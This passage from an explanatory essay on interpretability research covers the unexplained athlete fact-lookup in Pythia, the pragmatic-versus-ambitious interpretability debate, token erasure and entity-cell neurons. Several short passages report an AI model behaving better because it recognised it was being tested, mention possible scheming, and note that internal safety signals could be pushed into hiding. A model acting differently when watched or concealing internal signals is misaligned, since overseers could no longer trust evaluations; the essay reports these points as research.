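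A test by other researchers also found information about sport outside the circuit. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) kept the connections in the athlete circuit and ablated all the others. The circuit's accuracy depended heavily on the replacement activations. When these came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy was 0%, compared with 33% for random guessing. They always carried a wrong sport, and that signal outweighed the circuit's. Google DeepMind had used averages to remove the later attention heads, which is a gentler test because averages don't favour a wrong sport in this way.

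Miller and colleagues don't think the result refutes the original account, because Google DeepMind was trying to find where the model recalls an athlete's sport, not to list every connection that affects the answer. The exact set of connections is also "somewhat ambiguous", according to the AutoCircuit notes. The five layers are enough to recover the sport of most known athletes from their names, but other parts of the model also carry information about the sport. When those parts contain the wrong athlete's activations, they can override the lookup's output.

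## Trying to open the athlete lookup, and the case for leaving it closed

After isolating the athlete lookup, the Google DeepMind team tried to find out how its roughly 50,000 neurons turn a name into a sport. They concluded that the ambitious version of this goal had "mostly failed". They stopped after six or seven person-months on the whole project, having ruled out some simple explanations and begun to suspect that there was little else to find.

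### Two hypotheses about the neurons

The team proposed two explanations of how the neurons might recognise a particular combination of first name and surname. They didn't expect either to be exactly right, but stated both in a strong form so that experiments could refute them.

The simplest way to recognise a combination is with a single neuron. Let is_Michael be 1 when the first name is Michael and 0 otherwise, and define is_Jordan in the same way for the surname. Then the neuron

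ReLU(is_Michael + is_Jordan − 1)

outputs 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for any other name. (Pythia's neurons use GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU that can do nearly the same.) A model that gave every person a separate neuron would soon run out, so the team's first hypothesis, single-step detokenization, lets athletes share them. A neuron might check that the first name is Michael or Tim and that the surname is Jordan or Duncan. It would then also respond to "Tim Jordan", and it would add some of Jordan's facts to the output for Duncan. But each athlete would activate many neurons, each shared with a different set of people, so the right facts would add up and the wrong ones would average out. Every neuron would read the name directly and write facts directly, which means that one layer could in principle do the work of all five.

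Under the second hypothesis, hash and lookup, the early layers would first hash each name, turning it into a vector that looks random. Even names that share a token, such as "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Smith", would then get vectors at nearly right angles to each other. Neurons in later layers would match the hashed names to facts. A "baseball neuron", for example, could have input weights equal to the sum of the hashed vectors of all the baseball players the model knows. Without hashing, a baseball neuron that responded to two players would also respond to at least one of the names made by swapping their surnames.

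The single-step detokenization hypothesis predicts that the layers don't depend on one another and that the same neurons supply every fact about an athlete. The hash and lookup hypothesis allows different neurons to supply different facts. It predicts that the hashing layers process unknown names like known ones, and that the sport becomes readable only when the lookup begins.

### Testing for neurons that detect a full name

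To test whether the layers depend on one another, the team replaced the signal from each MLP layer to each later one with its average, without changing what either layer sent to the attention heads that read the sport. Performance fell considerably, especially when they cut the connections from layer 2. This suggests that the layers build on each other's results, but performance could also fall if layer 2 did the same thing to every name, such as doubling the surname's vector. Later layers would come to depend on that change, so cutting the connection would do damage even if layer 2 had computed nothing specific to the athlete.

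The next test used nine facts that the model knows about Michael Jordan, such as the year of his NBA draft (1984) and a year in which he played at the Olympics (1992). One at a time, the researchers replaced each neuron's activation at "Jordan" with its average over the 1,500 athletes and recorded the change in the log probability of each correct answer. If the same neurons supplied all nine facts, a neuron that mattered for one would matter for the others. But for nearly all of the 36 possible pairs of facts, the correlation between the neurons' effects was very low. Only the two years had a moderate correlation, perhaps because both answers are years. This kind of test is hard to interpret because other neurons can compensate for a missing one, but the hypothesis is that the neurons work independently, so compensation can't be used to defend it. One weakness of the test is that it covered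 only one athlete.

The third test asked whether the neurons that write the sport also detect the name. The team defined a neuron's non-linear excess for Michael Jordan as

E(Michael Jordan) − E(other first name, Jordan) − E(Michael, other surname) + E(neither)

where E is the neuron's average activation over names of that kind. The excess is positive for a neuron that requires both tokens, negative for one that accepts either, and zero for one that adds up separate contributions from the two:

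| Neuron | Michael Jordan | Keith Jordan | Michael Smith | Keith Smith | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND (needs both) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR (either is enough) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Linear (2 for Michael, 3 for Jordan) | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A neuron can have a positive excess just by passing on a combination that an earlier layer detected. The team therefore compared the excess before and after each neuron's GELU. Before its ReLU, the Michael Jordan neuron defined above has the values 1, 0, 0 and −1 for the four names in the table, which give an excess of zero. After the ReLU, the values are 1, 0, 0 and 0, which give an excess of 1, so this neuron computes the AND itself. A neuron that receives 1, 0, 0 and 0 from an earlier layer and passes them on has an excess of 1 both before and after its ReLU.

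The researchers calculated this for each athlete, using about 100 first names and 100 surnames. They weighted each neuron's increase by its direct effect on L16H20, the attention head that reads the sport, then added up the results and divided by the total excess in the sport score. Single-step detokenization predicts a ratio near 100%, but the median was about 23%. Names must therefore be recognised mostly by neurons whose output other neurons process further.

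The researchers consider this strong evidence against the hypothesis, but they are wary of the experiment because it takes "the difference of difference of differences" and involved many subjective choices. For instance, they ignored neurons whose excess rose only because the GELU had set a negative excess to nearly zero. Other ways of counting also gave ratios well below 100%. The results don't rule out a weaker hypothesis in which some neurons detect full names but each supply only a few facts.

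### A neuron for baseball

Although the computation is spread over many neurons, the team found one with a recognisable role. Neuron 6045 in layer 5 (L5N6045) is usually more active for baseball players than for other athletes. Its ROC AUC is 89.3%, meaning that it is more active for a random baseball player than for a random athlete from another sport 89.3% of the time. Replacing its activation with an average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, and setting it to zero raised it to 0.559.

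This neuron partly amplifies a signal that earlier layers have already produced. Its input and output weights have a cosine similarity of 0.456, where 1 would mean they point in the same direction and 0 that they are unrelated. The researchers removed this shared direction from the input weights, along with two directions that raise the baseball score through L16H20. The neuron's ROC AUC fell only from 88.7% to 83%, so it must also use information about baseball that isn't yet in the form L16H20 reads.

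In news articles, the baseball neuron responded to baseball and sometimes to other sports such as cricket, but on Wikipedia it also responded to "External" in "External Links". Other researchers have since reported neurons that respond selectively to a single person or thing. The athlete study's baseball neuron resembles what the hash and lookup hypothesis predicts for the later layers, but it is one neuron out of 50,000.

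### Testing for hashing

To find where the sport becomes readable, the team trained a probe on the residual stream after each layer, using 80% of the two-token names, and tested it on the other 20%. Before the first of the five layers, the probe was already right about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, because some names contain a clue to the sport. If the early layers only hashed the names, accuracy should stay flat until the lookup starts. It shouldn't fall, because the residual stream still carries the original name vectors. Instead, accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a larger rise between layers 4 and 5 that was partly due to the baseball neuron.

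The early layers also respond differently to names the model knows. The researchers paired every first name on their list with every surname, then compared the pairs that named known people with the rest. The MLP layers produced larger output vectors for known names, even in layer 1, which comes before the lookup. Layer 1 seems to help later attention heads tell whether a name belongs to an athlete.

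One test did favour hashing. If a layer treated names linearly, its outputs for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would add up to the same vector as its outputs for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. The team measured the distance between the two sums as a percentage of the distance when unrelated unknown names replaced the swapped ones. This was 60–70% for most of the MLP layers, compared with 20–40% when the team randomly shuffled the layers' weights. Training therefore seems to have made the layers mix the two halves of a name more thoroughly than an arbitrary nonlinear layer would. Hashing requires this mixing, but the layers may also be doing much else.

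Another result that seemed to favour the hypothesis was ambiguous. The researchers took each athlete's vector, removed its component in the space spanned by the other athletes' vectors, and fed the remainder to the baseball neuron. The neuron still separated baseball players from the other athletes with a ROC AUC of about 60%, where chance is 50%. This suggested that it was responding to something unique to each player. But if every baseball player's vector were a common "baseball" signal plus a lot of noise, some of the common signal would also remain after the subtraction.

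The strong form of hash and lookup is therefore also false. In a weaker form, the hashing layers also contain some information about the sport, and later layers strengthen it. This form fits all the results, but the team found it extremely hard to think of a result that it wouldn't fit. Even if a more precise account passed every test, other accounts might pass them too. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists this problem among the common gaps in claims about circuits.

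### Why there may be nothing but a table

After these failures, researchers at Google DeepMind argued that a lookup of this kind may have no explanation of the usual sort. They began with what they call pure memorisation, a task in which known examples help with a new one only by showing how common each answer is. For instance, knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers doesn't tell anyone which team Donovan Mitchell plays for.

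They distinguish two kinds of feature. A microfeature describes a single input or a small group of closely related ones, such as "is Michael Jordan". A macrofeature describes a general property that many inputs share, and it may help with new cases. "First name is George" is a macrofeature, but it is little help in predicting an athlete's sport. The terms come from an analogy with physics, where a gas's microstate is the position and velocity of every molecule, and its macrostate consists of overall properties such as pressure and volume.

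On any finite list of inputs, one can write a neuron exactly as a weighted sum of microfeatures. If a neuron outputs 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge, it is

3 × is_LeBron_James + 1 × is_Aaron_Judge + …

with one term for each remaining name. This is a lookup table, and it is correct by construction. Each layer's output is a sum of such tables, and so is the output of the network. Training has found a set of tables whose sum is high for the right sport and low for the others. But this reading is trivial. For 1,500 athletes and 50,000 neurons it has 75 million entries, all to account for 1,500 answers.

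The same is true of a network that has learned a rule. A neuron in an image classifier has a table with one entry for each picture in a finite collection, but "responds to a vertical edge on the left" may describe all the entries. In the modular addition networks, the table for one neuron has 3,481 entries, and a formula with one frequency and one phase nearly reproduces them. These shorter descriptions exist because edges and angles are macrofeatures that help with the task.

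In pure memorisation, no macrofeature of the input helps. If one did, the network could use it to make informed guesses about new cases, and the task would no longer be pure memorisation. The network's intermediate activations can therefore encode macrofeatures irrelevant to the answer, such as the first name, or arbitrary mixtures of microfeatures. They can also contain a rough early version of the answer, because each layer adds to the output. The researchers conclude that there is no circuit of meaningful intermediate steps to find, and that the only complete interpretation is the lookup table itself.

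### Arbitrary facts and orderly storage

This argument is convincing about the facts but less so about the network that stores them. The numbers in a telephone directory are arbitrary, but people can find one because the names are in alphabetical order. Similarly, if the network had used hash and lookup, the hashed vectors wouldn't have corresponded to any general property of athletes, but a researcher could still have said what each layer was doing and why. *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) gives a recipe for building MLPs that store facts, so a store of arbitrary facts can have a mechanism that people understand.

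The researchers acknowledge this possibility and suggest, for example, that each neuron might be a weak, independent classifier whose errors cancel out in the sum. They object on practical grounds that whenever they refuted one such hypothesis, many similar ones remained, often harder to test. They also doubt that an explanation without meaningful intermediate steps would be of much use.

The argument also covers only one fact per person, whereas a language model usually learns several. It could then make sense to recognise Michael Jordan once and retrieve all the facts from there, so "is Michael Jordan" would be a meaningful intermediate step even though it is a microfeature. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes an idealised MLP that combines the parts of a name and then retrieves associated facts such as "plays basketball". According to this account, superposition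 doesn't remove the stored associations, because they hold between directions in activation space instead of between neurons. The nine-fact experiment is evidence against a shared set of neurons for Michael Jordan, but weaker evidence against a shared direction, because the researchers ablated only one neuron at a time and such a direction could be spread over thousands.

The argument does imply that there is no particular reason to expect training to produce an orderly store. Nanda and colleagues point out that one neuron per person would be easy to understand but would waste neurons, and that there are probably many dense, unreadable ways to fit the same facts. They also acknowledge that 1,500 facts are few compared with the number of neurons they were trying to explain, so their data left the mechanism poorly determined.

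The best evidence on this would be a network trained on nothing but arbitrary facts. The team trained such networks, with one or two MLP layers, to map pairs of whole numbers to random labels. They said that these were no easier to interpret than Pythia and that they had found neither sparse circuits nor meaningful intermediate states. But the researcher Lawrence Chan noticed that the post that was supposed to contain this work didn't describe any trained networks. In January 2024 Chan added that the team said it had run several experiments and left them out because the results were all negative. The argument relies on those negative results, but nobody can judge how hard the team looked without a description of the methods.

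Few real tasks are pure memorisation. Google DeepMind calls the intermediate case memorisation with rules of thumb. Most English plurals end in "s", for example, but exceptions such as "children" have to be memorised. Facts can also be correlated, which makes them easier to memorise together than separately. In these cases a network may well have meaningful intermediate features for the part that follows a rule, and would need a table only for the exceptions.

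The athlete task isn't pure memorisation either, since some names contain clues to the sport. The model can also use correlated facts. If it has already retrieved "plays for the Chicago Bulls", it can infer basketball by a rule that covers every player on the team. The researchers had good reason to think that most of the athletes' sports require memorisation, but their argument doesn't show that everything in the five layers is arbitrary.

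### The recommendation and its reception

Nanda and colleagues advised other researchers to treat the early layers as a black box, "the thing that produces the multi-token embeddings", and to study which directions in those embeddings encode which facts and how later layers use them. Researchers already treat the token embedding table this way. The team expects the computation that matters most for safety to happen in the middle and late layers, where the model uses facts it has already retrieved.

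The researchers limited their comparison with the embedding table because that table's input is a single token, while other parts of a model respond to whole strings. They thought calling an entire language model a giant lookup table "isn't very productive", but considered the description acceptable for the athlete lookup because there are far fewer names of known people and things than possible strings. They also warned that they were generalising from athletes, and that recalling a fact in several steps might work differently.

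The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that, without understanding the mechanism, it may be hard to check that one has found all the facts these layers add. They suggest measuring how much of the model's performance on representative text the known facts account for. This would show whether a large share was missing but, like random sampling, it is insensitive to rare cases. Someone who wants to know whether a model has memorised one particular dangerous thing therefore can't use this check in place of knowing how the layers store facts.

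The researchers also doubted that sparse autoencoders would have made the project succeed. An autoencoder might find a feature for "plays basketball", or even one for "is Michael Jordan" if its dictionary were very large. But every neuron applies its own nonlinear function, so when a feature is spread over a whole layer, explaining how the layer produces it could require understanding every neuron.

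Chan agreed with much of this and gave a purer example of memorisation. Language models can often reproduce canary strings, which are unique, meaningless strings that people put into documents to check later whether a model has trained on them. A canary string has no macrofeatures, and Chan wasn't sure what a sparse autoencoder could do with one. Chan hoped that no "interesting" thinking in a model depends heavily on memorisation that nobody can interpret. It might then be enough to recognise the circuits that use the memorised facts. Chan would have studied more toy models of memorisation if the work had continued.

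Another reader, Roger Dearnaley, proposed retraining the five layers to change one athlete's sport while penalising any other change to the weights. The weights that changed would show where the model stores the fact. Nanda replied that this couldn't distinguish an edit to the stored fact from a new signal in another layer that cancels it. He thought earlier attempts to edit facts in language models had only inserted "louder facts" that drowned out the old ones.

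Nanda later called the results "fairly negative" in the forum's annual review of posts from 2023. He still rated the circuit analysis highly, but said that the project had taken too long and that few people had built on it. His main lesson was to try other approaches, such as transcoders, and to be less optimistic about ambitious interpretability. It is fair to count the failure as evidence, since an experienced team with a well-isolated component couldn't explain it. But the team had deliberately picked a task with as little structure as possible, so the failure is weaker evidence about layers that compute by rules.

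### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

The recommendation to leave one lookup closed grew into a broader change of direction. Nanda, who leads the team, had once hoped to reverse-engineer models completely, but had moved away from that hope by the time Wiblin recorded their interview in July 2025. Wiblin described the new hope as picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time, with other safety methods filling the gaps. The team set out its new approach in December 2025 in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

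Under this approach, researchers choose a problem that matters for the safety of future AI and test their methods on a proxy task, a measurable version of the problem in today's models. They try the simplest methods first and don't insist on understanding the mechanism. The main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts and worked better than directions from sparse autoencoders. Nanda (2025) used the same case in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* to argue for tying research to objective tasks.

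A footnote in the DeepMind post comes closest to the athlete lookup. The team thinks networks have some legible structure, which accounts for the main influences on their behaviour, and "a long tail of increasingly messy and arcane heuristics" that also affects performance. Interpretability's successes have come from the legible part. The team is content to ignore the rest or bound its influence, and accepts an incomplete understanding. The researchers said that "in a strictly technical sense" this does amount to giving up on complete reverse engineering. They still want some people to pursue that goal, but think that work should prove its worth on practical tasks like any other method.

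Four days later Leo Gao, who had worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, replied with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compared pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives only a little information and the resulting picture can mislead, whereas a proper debugger shows at once which assumptions were wrong. The difference matters most when different explanations predict the same behaviour, for example when a model may be scheming. Gao added that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working. Craver had also given this as a reason to want mechanisms.

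Gao's evidence of progress was that circuits have become much simpler. The 2022 circuit for the sentence about Mary and John has more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, while the sparse models perform tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao conceded that these are new models, trained to be interpretable, and that every existing method still scores zero on the strictest tests of an explanation. The comparison also doesn't settle whether the athlete lookup can be opened. Closing a quotation mark follows a rule, and finding a small circuit for a rule doesn't show that memorised facts will have small circuits too.

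One commenter on Gao's post made a related argument that full understanding is impossible, because AI systems absorb much of the detail of the world and no person can hold all of it in mind. Even answering a single question with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates the answer. The commenter asked how ambitious interpretability would differ from pragmatic interpretability if its researchers settled for good but uncertain arguments. Another commenter replied that pragmatic methods can ultimately achieve less. Using a signal from inside a model to correct its behaviour creates pressure for that signal to become hidden, and a deeper understanding might be harder to evade.

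Critics of the pragmatic turn also objected to how it would affect which research gets done. In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Others answered that most progress comes from small improvements. A long-standing sceptic of mechanistic interpretability welcomed the change and said the outcome had been foreseeable. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) objects to judging interpretability tools by their results on a chosen task. The DeepMind team had itself warned of a version of this problem, in which a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could do very well on a test but miss strategic deception.

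Some defenders of the ambitious goal point out that neural networks should be easier to study than living things. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* notes that they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that harder material doesn't discourage biologists. Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability* rejects the idea that AI has to be a black box. Full access to the weights is an advantage, but the DeepMind team had it too. They could repeat any experiment on the athlete lookup as often as they liked, but they had no short description to look for.

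By late 2026, pragmatic and ambitious interpretability were two of six orientations in the field, by Barez and colleagues' count. Another was the study of how models learn. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) argues that each camp gets something right and misses something. The two camps disagree less about the athlete lookup than they seem to. If the five layers do contain a memorised table, someone pursuing ambitious interpretability could accept a complete table as the explanation, but the list of 1,500 sports is incomplete.

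A mathematician who commented on Gao's post asked whether explanations might hold only for particular regions of the data. Researchers could then cover all the relevant inputs with small sets, each with its own mechanistic explanation, and still have no single explanation that holds for every input. The athlete circuit is already local in this way, because the team simplified it for one set of names and one kind of fact.

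## Words and names of several tokens: does the closed-table picture hold?

The athlete circuit describes what five layers do with 1,500 names. While working on it, the Google DeepMind team came to suspect that the first 10–20% of a language model's layers mainly combine neighbouring tokens, whatever the text is about, and that information from more than about ten tokens back arrives in later layers. If so, one could treat the early layers as a larger embedding table, with entries for whole words and names. This hypothesis goes further than the claim that a multi-token embedding forms at the end of an athlete's name, because it covers every token in ordinary text and implies that the early layers do little other work, such as detecting a text's language.

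### Cutting the prompt short

The researchers tested this on prompts from the Pile, a large public collection of text. They ran the model on a full prompt and again on only its last five tokens, then compared the residual stream at the final token after each layer using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction. All the vectors share a large component that would make any two look alike, so the researchers first subtracted the average vector.

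Similarity was highest in the earliest layers, fell gradually until about layer 10, then roughly levelled off before rising in the last layer. It stayed below 1 even in the early layers, and keeping ten tokens instead of five usually didn't bring it close to 1. As a rough guide, the researchers suggest squaring the similarity, so if a vector encodes 100 independent pieces of information, a similarity of 0.9 means that about 81 of them remain after the cut. They describe the result as a soft specialisation in nearby tokens.

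The early layers do use the few tokens before the current one. Each layer adds only a little to the residual stream, so early vectors could have consisted mostly of the current token's embedding, which doesn't change when the earlier text is removed. That might have explained the decline. To check, the researchers cut prompts down to the current token alone. Similarity was then much lower than with five tokens, even just after the first layer.

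These figures are medians, and some tokens changed far more than others. With ten tokens kept, words and word fragments had extremely similar vectors after the first layer, but punctuation and common words such as "of" and "they" had much less similar ones. The researchers compiled their list of 23 common words by looking for tokens with low similarity, so that group was bound to score low. Punctuation is a more natural category. They guess that a fragment means little until the model has joined it to its neighbours, whereas at a comma the model can immediately start collecting information from further back. For instance, commas sometimes summarise the sentiment of a whole clause, which may be longer than ten tokens.

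A table indexed by the last few tokens is therefore a good approximation for pieces of words and names, but a poor one for the punctuation and function words between them. A full table would also be impossibly large, since a vocabulary of 50,000 gives about 3 × 10²³ sequences of five tokens. A table is practical only if the model treats relatively few of these sequences as units and someone can identify them.

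### Token erasure

Tokenizers often split words at points unrelated to meaning. The tokenizer of Llama-2-7b, a Meta model with a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) proposed that models learn an implicit vocabulary of token sequences that they treat as single units. These could be words, names such as "Neil Young", or idioms such as "break a leg", whose meaning doesn't follow from the parts.

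To look for these units, Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes at every layer to identify the current token, the three tokens before it, and the next token. At the last token of a name, the probes' accuracy for the current and preceding tokens fell sharply over the early layers, but this didn't happen at the name's earlier tokens. In "Star Wars", for example, the model seems to overwrite the record of both tokens at "Wars" while it forms a representation of the films. They call this token erasure, and they also found it at the ends of ordinary words that span several tokens.

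They turned the effect into a score for any sequence of n tokens, from position p to position q:

ψ = [δ(q, 0) + Σ ± δ(t, i)] / (1 + 2n)

Here δ(t, i) is the drop, between layer 1 and layer 9, in the probability that a probe at position t assigns to the correct token i places away. The sum covers every position t in the sequence and the two tokens before each (i = −1 and −2). A drop is added if the earlier token belongs to the sequence and subtracted if it lies outside. So if the model erases all three tokens of "Cal|g|ary", the drop for "Cal" is subtracted from the score of the fragment "g|ary", because "Cal" lies outside it. The separate term δ(q, 0) raises the score if the last token itself is erased.

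Feucht and colleagues scored every sequence in a document, then divided the document into segments by choosing the highest-scoring sequences first. In a passage about the jazz pianist Thelonious Monk, "dramatic" and "twists" scored highest. The segments "flat ninths," (including the comma) and ", and fast whole", which is meaningless, scored lower.

From 500 Wikipedia articles, the researchers collected about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7b. About 45% were words or names of several tokens, but the list included less than 2% of all such words in the articles. For Llama-3-8b they collected about 900 sequences, of which only 5% were words or names. Many of the others were longer expressions, such as "gold medalists" and "thank you for your understanding". The lower share of words makes some sense, because Llama-3-8b's token vocabulary is four times as large, so the model has fewer words to assemble.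 Nobody has a correct list to compare these sequences with. One of the ten highest-scoring sequences for Llama-2-7b in text from the Pile was a row of 72 equals signs, and the researchers can't tell whether the model treats such a row as a unit or the method made a mistake.

### An inner lexicon with words missing

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) split single-token words into pieces, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", to test whether the model could still identify them. They looked for the vocabulary entry whose embedding was closest to the vector at the last piece. In layer 15 of Llama-2-7b, that entry was the original word more than 80% of the time. When they introduced a typo instead, the model still recovered the correctly spelled word in about 40% of cases.

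Words that have no token of their own needed a different test, so the researchers used Patchscopes to insert the vector into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a word. With vectors from the best layers, the model produced the right word 64% of the time. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector worked.

This result suggests that erasure is probably a recoding of the information rather than a loss of it. To repeat "unhappiness", the model has to output "un", "h" and "appiness", so the vector must still determine those tokens in layers where the linear probes are losing them. The vector identifies the word, much as an entry in a table of words would, and the model can work out the spelling from that.

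Kaplan and colleagues also found evidence that the MLP layers supply these entries. They split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing", then removed the MLP outputs that most resembled the whole word, which occurred in about 5% of layers. The share of words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%, while removing random outputs made almost no difference. Some of that drop follows from the method, because they used the same kind of resemblance to choose the outputs and to score the result. A second experiment avoids this problem by testing whether the model could name a country's capital when the country's name was split in two. It was correct 88% of the time with nothing removed, 74% with random MLP outputs removed, and 41% with the outputs that resembled the country's name removed.

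They describe the lexicon as "soft", since several vectors can combine to form one word and more than one layer can store it. They were still able to move some of its entries into the real embedding table. They took the vector for a word from the earliest layer where the model could repeat the word, converted it into an embedding, and added it as a new row. The conversion required a short training run but no change to the model's existing weights. On Wikipedia text, overall next-token accuracy fell slightly, from 52.2% to 51.9%, while accuracy on the added words fell from 32.2% to 28.4%. So for many words the model recognises, one table row can replace most of the work of joining the tokens.

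### A domain without a complete list

The embedding table has an exact list of inputs, and the athlete researchers chose their own list of names. The implicit vocabulary has no such list, and its contents depend on which texts a researcher scans, which method they use and where they set the cut-off. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) reports that models tend to assemble the beginnings of a word step by step before they form the whole word. The fragment "the" can occur in both "they" and "either", with a different vector in each, so a table that included fragments would need several entries for the same string.

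Checking whether a model recognises a particular string is much easier than listing every string it recognises. Someone interested in one chemical's name can run that name through the model. To be sure of finding every four-token unit, such as "northeastern", they would have to test all of Llama-2-7b's roughly 10¹⁸ four-token sequences. An approximate list is therefore good enough for studying the entries on it, but it can't support a claim that the early layers have no entry of a certain kind. Someone checking a model for dangerous knowledge would often want to establish exactly that kind of absence.

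### How the pieces are joined

Kamoda and colleagues have opened part of this box. They calculated from GPT-2's weights which tokens each first-layer head attends to most strongly, and compared the results with how often tokens appear side by side in web text. For head 7, which links "iens" to " sap", the results identified a token's frequent predecessors with an average score of 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. For head 1, which attends to repeats of the current token, the score was 0.40. The heads attend more to nearby tokens because of two patterns in the position vectors, a steady slope and a wave. The first layer is thus set up to combine tokens that are close together and often form a word. Kamoda and colleagues couldn't explain how the model avoids combining tokens when the current one is already a complete word, and they analysed only the attention heads.

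Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, also followed the process through the MLP layers of Llama-2-7b. They artificially split words that exist as single tokens, then compared the last piece's vector near the end of the model with the intact word's. Some splits work much better than others. After "ad|vanced", the model predicts continuations like "technology", much as it does after the intact word. After "advance|d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treats the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet".

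They then paired successful splits with failed ones. Some pairs share the last piece, such as "po|or", which works, and "err|or", which doesn't. The last position starts with the same embedding in both, so any difference must arrive through attention. The researchers copied the output of the attention heads in layer 1 (the second layer) from the successful split into the failed one. On average, this closed 53% of the gap between the failed run and a successful reconstruction of "poor". Other pairs share the first piece, such as "fo|lder" and "fo|od". For these, copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the layer 1 MLP output closed 53%.

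So the attention heads bring information about the first piece, and the MLP combines it with the second. Three heads account for most of the attention effect. Their output has an average cosine similarity of only 0.053 with the embedding of the whole word, so the whole word isn't represented until the MLP combines the pieces.

Busigin and Pinter argue that the MLP doesn't retrieve words from a table of discrete entries. When they multiplied its output by a factor rising from 0 to 1, the reconstruction improved smoothly. But this result doesn't rule out a table, because scaling a stored vector after the MLP had retrieved it would also have a gradual effect. A better test would be to gradually change the MLP's input from one word to another and check whether its output jumps.

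Their results are more useful for deciding where a black box should end. In Llama-2-7b, two-token words are mostly complete by layer 2 and six-token words by layer 6. The positions in between relay information from the first piece. All twelve models they tested divided the work between attention and MLP in the same way, but models using RoPE, which encodes the relative distance between tokens, needed one to five layers, while models with a learned vector for each absolute position, as in GPT-2, needed five to ten.

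The method requires a single-token version of every word, which rules out most names and rare words, including the athletes' names. A table of multi-token entries matters most for these words. How the neurons in the layer 1 MLP combine the pieces of a word also remains unexplained.

### Entity cells

The researchers who studied athletes had rejected the idea that individual neurons each recognise a full name and supply all the facts about that person. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, found neurons that seem to come close to this in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They call these neurons entity cells, after the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one particular person.

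They chose 200 well-known people, places, films and other entities, and wrote prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". For each MLP neuron, they recorded the activation at the last token of the name and standardised it against 399 generic prompts. They then calculated

score = (average activation)² / (standard deviation of the activation)

A neuron scores highly if its activation for the name is strong and nearly the same in every prompt. The search covered all 28 layers, but the top neuron was in layers 0 to 5 for 99% of the entities.

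Some neuron will always score highest in a search through half a million, so the interventions are more important than the score. In the first intervention, the researchers multiplied the neuron's activation by a negative number. Multiplying the Obama neuron's activation by −3 reduced the model's recall of facts about Obama from 1 to 0.123 on their scale, while its recall for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 had a similarly selective effect.

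In the second intervention, they replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X the average vector for all entities, and switched on one entity's cells. They used 109 questions for which the right answer was among the model's top five next tokens when the question contained the real name. The answer was in the top five 63.3% of the time with the right entity's cells switched on, and 1.8% of the time with another entity's cells or with only the average vector. Switching on a single cell usually worked as well as switching on several.

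Neither intervention shows what the neuron does at its normal strength. A factor of −3 makes the neuron subtract three times its usual contribution instead of just silencing it, which could also cancel the same signal from other neurons. In the injection experiment, the researchers chose the best strength for each entity from nine options, the largest of which was 200 times the neuron's normal difference from the average. They acknowledge that this choice may be optimistic. The experiments show that later layers respond to the direction these neurons write in and that one neuron is enough to push the model along it, but other neurons may normally supply much of the same signal.

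Most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama" led to the same top neuron. "FBI" and its full form also shared a top neuron, as did "Paris" in several languages. A table indexed by token sequences would need a separate entry for each of these strings. If the variants of each name all lead to one neuron, the early layers contain something closer to a list of people and places, which would be much shorter than such a table.

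However, some of the neurons listed in the paper's appendix may have a simpler explanation, which is that they respond to the last word of a name instead of the whole name. Japan and the Empire of Japan share a neuron, as do Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy and Helen of Troy. In each pair, the longer name ends with the shorter one. Many of the 200 entities, including the films *Up* and *Cars*, are single words, so their neurons reveal little about how a model joins tokens.

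Yona and colleagues repeated the search in other models. The version of Qwen2.5-7B that Alibaba trained to follow instructions had the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities. Models from other developers gave much weaker results:

| Model | Entities whose cell passed the suppression test | Of these, passed the injection test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
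| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

The athlete researchers may therefore have reached a different conclusion partly because they studied a different model. They also used a gentler test, replacing each neuron's activation with its average. Finding an entity cell still doesn't resolve the step they couldn't explain. The Obama neuron is in layer 2, and someone would have to work out how its input weights pick out Obama and how much of that recognition happens in the two layers before it.

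### The return to neurons

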